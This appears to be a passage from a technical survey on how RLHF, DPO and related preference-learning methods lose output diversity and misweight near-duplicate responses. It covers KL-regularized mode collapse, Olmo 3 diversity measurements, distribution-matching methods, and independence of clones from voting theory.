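More recent work has extended this analysis to reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and compare any two responses:

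log [π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

Van Roy and his co-authors point out that when the reference model gives two responses equal probability, a small difference in reward becomes an enormous difference in probability. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. They also note that when the rewards are equal, the odds stay where the reference model had them, whatever the value of β. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't make a correct but unusual answer any more likely relative to a correct and familiar one.

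In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula predicts that equal rewards will preserve the base model's odds, so it doesn't account for this result unless those odds were already extremely lopsided. Chance is a plausible cause, because whichever answer happens to come up more often in the samples is reinforced more, and a weak penalty does little to pull the model back. If so, the shape of the optimum only partly explains the collapse.

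Their correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good responses that the reference model considers unlikely, by just enough to make all good responses equally probable at the optimum. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Preference matching cancels the reference model in much the same way but keeps the differences in reward. In the one-token case, MARA's target would be an even split if both responses counted as good, while the target of preference matching would be a split of two-thirds to one-third.

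A KL penalty can keep the minority's response possible but very unlikely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the reference model gives every action some probability, the penalised optimum does too, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto one action. But in the one-token case with β = 0.1, the minority's response keeps a probability of only about 1 in 3,400, even though a third of people prefer it.

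The penalty works better when the base model is already capable. If it spreads its probability over several good answers and the reward rates them equally, the optimum preserves their proportions exactly. This describes mathematics problems with several valid solutions better than contested questions, where even the smallest majority produces a difference in reward.

### Where models lose their diversity

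Reward may not be the main cause of the loss in a full training pipeline. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied three lines of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The Think line learned to reason step by step before answering, the Instruct line learned to answer directly, and the RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning.

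| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

*Changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.*

The Think line lost most of its diversity while learning to imitate worked answers from only two other models, before its training used any preference data or reward. Instruct started from the collapsed Think checkpoint and regained some variety when its developers trained it on broader data, then lost much of it again at the DPO stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data matters a great deal. But the two lines also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

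The small losses from reinforcement learning do not show that RLHF has little effect on diversity, because that stage relied on checkable rewards. DPO is the stage closest to learning from preferences, and it removed 23 points of diversity where diversity remained. Reinforcement learning also had large effects on particular tasks that the averages do not show. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct line's diversity by 37 per cent of the base model's level.

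Some of the lost variety came from incorrect responses. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss across all responses with the loss among correct ones. On a test of following instructions, 83 per cent of the drop remained among correct responses, but on one programming benchmark only 38 per cent did. Even on questions about contested values, where Think lost 78 per cent, the measure shows only that the responses became more alike, because the base model's variety did not measure any population's preferences.

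### Training towards chosen proportions

Some methods increase variety without setting a target for how often each answer should appear. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one that gives a model several numbered roles and rewards each role for acceptable responses that differ from the other roles' responses. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. A model that named 40 shades equally often would be very diverse, but it would badly misrepresent a population in which half the people would say "navy".

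Other methods do specify a distribution. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) sample a group of responses and give each a target probability proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by a temperature. They then train the model to bring its relative probabilities for these responses, computed from the average log-probability per token, closer to the targets. With two responses and a temperature of one, the targets follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the model's relative probabilities are the same as ILHF's prediction except that log-probabilities are divided by length, as in SimPO.

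They aimed to find better solutions to hard routing and partitioning problems, and solution quality rose from 40.1 to 43.9 per cent of a near-optimal baseline. They blame collapse on the direction of the KL divergence that standard training minimises, which lets a model ignore some of the target's peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, because a model flexible enough to match its target exactly will do so whichever direction of the divergence is minimised. They argue that it matters more whether the target itself is spread out.

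The most direct test of matching proportions comes from Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, a study from Meta. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems while writing its solutions in five languages in set proportions. For each problem the model produced 16 solutions, and each solution earned a reward for being correct plus a reward that depended on its language. In one version the second part is

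log (target share) − log (share among the 16 solutions)

so languages that appear too rarely earn more. This is preference matching applied to categories, with the logarithm of the target share as the reward.

The authors first fine-tuned the model to use the five languages about equally. When they then rewarded only correctness, the model shifted mostly to Chinese on one set of problems and Spanish on the other. With the added reward, it continued to use the languages about equally. The median Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of about 0.69, was below 0.01 on both sets. The method also worked for programming languages and for a target that excluded two of the five options, although some versions of the reward matched that target poorly.

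Matching typically lowered accuracy on the mathematics and programming tasks by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, partly because the targets required languages in which the model was weaker. This loss of accuracy would not arise for questions of taste, which have no correct answer.

Reinforcement learning can therefore keep a real model at chosen proportions, but Kulkarni and colleagues chose the proportions themselves and could sort every response into one of five categories. For most open-ended prompts, developers don't have the population's shares or an agreed set of categories. The method also depends on each category appearing in the samples. Once all 16 solutions are in the same language, they earn the same language reward. That reward cancels out of the update, so nothing brings the missing languages back. ILHF has the same weakness when a nearly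 agglomerative model keeps producing identical pairs.

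## Near-identical responses and the authors' critique of their own method

People mostly care about what a response means, and many sequences of tokens mean nearly the same thing. Clones are responses so alike that people are indifferent between them. In December 2023, seven months after proposing ILHF, Xu and colleagues showed that clones can make ILHF favour an answer that fewer people want. They traced the failure to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), an assumption that ILHF shares with the usual reward models and DPO.

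### Dogs, cats and felines

Suppose a model has to guess someone's favourite pet in a population where half prefer dogs and half prefer cats. People split evenly when the options are "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added, dog lovers still choose "dog", but cat lovers pick one of the two synonyms at random, so the shares become 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 each for "cat" and "feline".

A logit model cannot reproduce this, because it makes each option's share proportional to the exponential of its reward. If "cat" and "dog" have equal rewards, each gets half. Adding a synonym for "cat" with the same reward gives each of the three options one-third, so the share for "dog" falls from one-half to one-third.

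In the sense that Duncan Luce gave the term in 1959, IIA means that the ratio of two options' shares is the same whatever else is on offer. For any two sets of options S and T that both contain x and y,

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T)

In the pet example, the ratio of "dog" to "cat" is 1 without "feline" and 2 with it. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a version with eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The logit model gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent. Pitis still recommends the logit model where options are independent, because developers can then add or remove options without changing the preferences among the rest.

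### How clones distort inclusive learning

Xu and colleagues analyse a population with two kinds of people. Sixty per cent want a response of type 1, 40 per cent want one of type 2, and nobody cares which response of their preferred type they get. There are 10 possible responses of type 1 and n of type 2.

Whenever a comparison includes one response of each type, 60 per cent of people choose type 1. The inclusive learning loss is lowest when the model's odds match the population's, so each type 1 response must be 1.5 times as likely as each type 2 response. If each type 2 response has probability q, the type 1 responses have a total of 10 × 1.5q = 15q and the type 2 responses a total of nq. Therefore

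P(type 1) = 15 / (15 + n)

This is 0.60 when n is 10, 0.13 when n is 100 and 0.015 when n is 1,000. Changing n does not affect how anyone chooses between two responses, and the model predicts every comparison as well as possible. It still ends up almost always giving the answer that the minority wants.

The inclusive score would not reveal the problem, because it is the same loss with its sign reversed. With n at 1,000, the failed model scores about −0.67 on an average comparison between the types. A model that gave type 1 responses 60 per cent of the time would make each of them 150 times as likely as each type 2 response, and would score lower, at about −2.01. Arumugam and colleagues' theorem that the fully inclusive model scores best does not cover this population, because it assumes a logit model.

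Xu and colleagues prove that even with a KL penalty, given enough data, the probability of a type 1 response still goes to zero as n grows. In their simulations it fell even though the starting model gave type 1 responses 80 per cent of the time. They prove a similar result for SLiC. Without its penalty, SLiC makes each type 1 response e^δ times as likely as each type 2 response, so the total probability of type 1 responses is 10e^δ / (10e^δ + n).

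The 2023 experiments could not have exposed any of this. The one-token problem has only two possible responses, and they mean different things. In the synthetic language, the simulated people chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with a separate level of support for each string, so an idea that can be worded in many ways really does have more support.

Xu and colleagues predict a bias towards long answers in real models. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer an idea that takes about ten words to express, and 40 per cent prefer one that takes about a thousand. There are vastly more ways to word the second idea, so inclusive learning would tend to produce it. They did not test this on a language model. Meng and colleagues' ablation is consistent with the prediction, since their model wrote long, repetitive text when they stopped dividing log-probabilities by length. Pure preference matching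 produced nonsense in Xiao and colleagues' work for a similar reason.

### Reward models and DPO

A separate reward model avoids the problem when annotators compare pairs. In the same population, it gives type 1 responses a reward about 0.41 (log 1.5) higher than type 2 responses. A policy trained to maximise reward then produces type 1 responses, however many clones type 2 has.

DPO on pairs also gives a result that does not depend on n. It makes each response's probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r/β). If the reference model gives type 2 responses a total probability of R₂, each of the n clones starts with R₂/n, and adding them up gives R₂ again. With R₁ for the reference model's total on type 1,

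P(type 1) / P(type 2) = (R₁/R₂) × 1.5^(1/β)

In DPO, extra wordings of an idea only divide up the probability that the reference model already gave to that idea. The main loss in inclusive learning has no such starting weights, so every extra wording adds to the idea's total.

But this does not make DPO inclusive, because the reference model still skews the result. If the reference model gives type 1 responses 80 per cent of the time, DPO with β = 1 favours them by 6 to 1, while the population's odds are 1.5 to 1.

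Both methods can fail when annotators choose from three or more responses. For example, if two responses are type 1 and one is type 2, type 1 supporters may split their choices, giving shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit reward model fitted to these shares assigns the type 2 response a reward log(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than either type 1 response, and policy optimisation then favours the less popular type.

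Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this happens whenever type 1's support is below its average share of the options in choice sets that contain both types. With pairs, this threshold is always one-half, so the majority wins. If the model that writes the options produces type 1 responses 80 per cent of the time, the threshold is 60 per cent with three options, 66 per cent with four and 78 per cent with ten. With more than two options, popular answers therefore need more support to earn the higher reward when the model already writes them most of the time. Larger choice sets occur in practice, for instance when software suggests several replies to a customer service agent, who picks one.

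### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues tested this on a real reward model using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short "no", while GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, added some information about him. They built two training sets of 800 queries each, one with a single response from each model per query and the other with one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses per query.

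The authors also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. In 30 per cent of cases they asked it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer, and in the other 70 per cent as someone who wanted to learn about the question. It picked a GPT-4 response in about 70 per cent of queries of either size. They then trained reward models based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

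After training on pairs, the reward model predicted the annotator's choice about 70 per cent of the time, which is what someone would achieve by always picking GPT-4. After training on sets of four, its accuracy was below 50 per cent, and it tended to give GPT-3.5 the higher score. The logit model explains why. The single GPT-3.5 response gets 30 per cent of the choices, and each GPT-4 response gets a third of the remaining 70 per cent. The predicted share for GPT-3.5 in a contest between two responses is therefore

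0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/3) = 0.56

The failure depends on the imbalance. With two responses from each model, each GPT-3.5 response would get 15 per cent and each GPT-4 response 35 per cent, and the reward model would learn the right order. The paper reports only one prompt in detail, although the authors say others gave similar results. The annotators were also simulated. The experiment is good evidence that multi-way choices can lead an ordinary reward model to learn the wrong order, but it did not test inclusive learning. The evidence for inclusive learning is still the proof and the small simulations.

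### What pairs can and cannot fix

A developer who has already collected multi-way choices could convert them into pairs in which the chosen response beats each of the others. Xu and colleagues suggest this kind of conversion as a heuristic that might be more robust, but warn that it may have other flaws.

In the Oppenheimer case, the simplest conversion reproduces the original error. A chosen GPT-3.5 response beats three GPT-4 responses, but a chosen GPT-4 response beats only one GPT-3.5 response, because the other two responses it beats are also from GPT-4. Per 100 queries, GPT-3.5 therefore wins 90 of the comparisons between the two models and GPT-4 wins 70, so GPT-3.5's share is again 56 per cent. The conversion would work if annotators ranked all four responses and put every response of their preferred kind first, because GPT-3.5 would then win 90 of 300 comparisons, or 30 per cent.

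Asking people to compare pairs directly avoids this error but loses information about which responses are clones. In the pet example, every pair is a tie, as it would be if the population were divided equally among three different animals. A method that uses only the pairwise results, and treats options with identical results alike, must give each word one-third.

Kim and colleagues' method for proportional alignment has this problem. It weights each response by its lowest win rate against any other response, because the share of people who like a response best cannot exceed that rate. Each pet word gets a weight of one-half and so a probability of one-third. In the population with two types, type 1 responses get a weight of 0.5, from ties with their own clones, and type 2 responses get 0.4. The total probability of type 1 responses is then 12.5/(12.5 + n), slightly worse than under inclusive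 learning. In one of their language-model tests, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort responses into groups before measuring proportions, but the method itself does not group them.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this limit. In its model, each person's values for the options come from a joint normal distribution, so someone who likes one option may also tend to like another. Infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise results, but choices of the best of three options are enough to identify the distribution, up to changes that affect nobody's choices. The three-way pet question, for example, separates the two cases because "dog" gets one-half instead of one-third. Multi-way choices can therefore help find clones, as long as the developer does not fit a logit model to them. However, the theorem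 covers a fixed list of options and its assumptions exclude exact clones, so applying it to open-ended text would take further work.

### Independence of clones

Voting theorists call the missing property independence of clones. A voting rule has this property if adding or removing a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change whether one of the copies wins or whether any other candidate wins. Candidates count as clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them, even if voters have a favourite among the clones. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, in which two Republicans together received about 182,000 votes but lost to a Democrat with about 117,000.

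Berker and colleagues argue that independence of clones may be too weak, because it leaves open which clone wins. They study a stronger condition, composition consistency, under which a rule picks the best group of clones and then the best member of that group. They apply these ideas to elections, drafts of a text and rankings of AI systems. For RLHF, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) cites an earlier position paper by Vincent Conitzer and others, who called independence of clones desirable because chatbot responses can be very similar.

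The fully inclusive model already has a version of this property. It gives the favourite response of a randomly chosen person, so adding a reworded copy of a response may split that response's supporters but cannot draw supporters from other responses. The clone problem therefore comes from using a logit model to estimate the shares, not from the aim of inclusive learning.

Procaccia and colleagues call an RLHF method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate response barely changes the rewards it learns. They prove that the standard estimator lacks this property even on pairwise comparisons. With only two types of response, the majority's type still ranks first after a near-duplicate is added, but with three types the order can change. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a description of Paris about art to one about romance, 80 per cent prefer romance to food, and 55 per cent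 prefer art to food. If every pair appears equally often, the standard estimator ranks responses by average win rate. Counting each response as tied with itself, romance averages 0.567 and art 0.550. Adding a second description about art lowers romance to 0.525 and art to 0.538, which puts art first.

To fix this, they give less weight to comparisons between responses that have close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and weight it by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. In their illustration, three points at the corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of the third point, it and the copy have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two points lose little.

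For a case study, they had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding clones to the data moved the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the average rewards under the weighted method. The case study used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the authors say it doesn't show how common clones are in practice.

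The weights would not fix inclusive learning. In the population with two types, the model already fits every comparison exactly, so changing how much each comparison counts leaves the answer at 15/(15 + n). The weights address the problem of one reward function having to compromise between conflicting comparisons, whereas inclusive learning fails because it adds up the probabilities of the clones.

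### Two meanings of IIA

Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticise RLHF for violating IIA, while Xu and colleagues criticise it for assuming IIA. Both are right, because the term has two meanings. In social choice theory, IIA means that a group's preference between two options depends only on how its members rank those two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show the violation with an example about colours. When the only options are red and blue, RLHF favours blue, the majority's choice. Adding green, which everyone ranks just below red, makes RLHF switch to red, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

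Once the rewards are fixed, the predicted odds of red against blue are the same with or without green, so Luce's condition holds. But adding green adds comparisons to the training data, and refitting changes the rewards. The social-choice condition rules out that change. Nobody ranks blue between red and green, which makes green a clone of red in the voting sense, so the example also violates independence of clones.

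Their alternative is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in more than half of comparisons on average. A model can approach it by training against copies of itself. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this training kept nearly all the probability on blue with or without green, while standard RLHF moved from blue to red.

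Maximal lotteries are robust to clones, but they are not inclusive. If one response beats every other, it gets all the probability, even if it wins narrowly. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can give such a response all the probability and also guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its proportional share. The table compares the methods for the population in which 60 per cent of people want type 1.

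| Method | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive learning | 60% | 13% | 1.5% |
| SLiC with δ = 1 | 73% | 21% | 2.6% |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 56% | 11% | 1.2% |
| DPO with β = 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Each figure is the probability of a type 1 response. Inclusive learning and SLiC have no KL penalty here, and DPO starts from a model that gives type 1 responses 80 per cent of the time.*

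### Grouping responses by meaning

A more direct fix would apply the inclusive learning loss to groups of clones instead of single responses. If the loss used the model's total probability for each type instead of its probability for each string, it would be lowest when type 1 had a total probability of 60 per cent, for any n.

The nested logit, a choice model from economics, works in a similar way, and Pitis recommends it for near-duplicates. It divides the options into groups and models the choice of a group separately from the choice within it. When all options are equally good, a group of m paraphrases has a weight of m^λ, where λ usually lies between 0 and 1. With ten paraphrases and one distinct response, the paraphrases together get 91 per cent of the probability at λ = 1, which is the ordinary logit, 76 per cent at λ = 0.5, and close to half as λ approaches zero. In July 2026 Pitis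 wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet developed RLHF with a nested logit.

*MixDPO* (2026) draws on another alternative, the mixed logit, in which the weight on each feature of an option varies from person to person. Dog lovers and cat lovers can then have different rewards, which is enough to produce the shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But pairwise data would still not distinguish "feline" from a third animal.

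Grouping responses requires deciding which ones belong together and adding up their probabilities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) does this when measuring a model's answers to short questions. The procedure samples 100 answers of at most eight tokens, groups those with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and adds the probabilities within each group. A full-length article has far too many possible wordings for 100 samples to cover, so the totals would be much harder to estimate.

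It is also less clear which articles are clones. A reader who wants the argument might count two drafts that make the same case in different styles as one response, but the amateur writer in Arumugam and colleagues' example cares about style and would count them as two.
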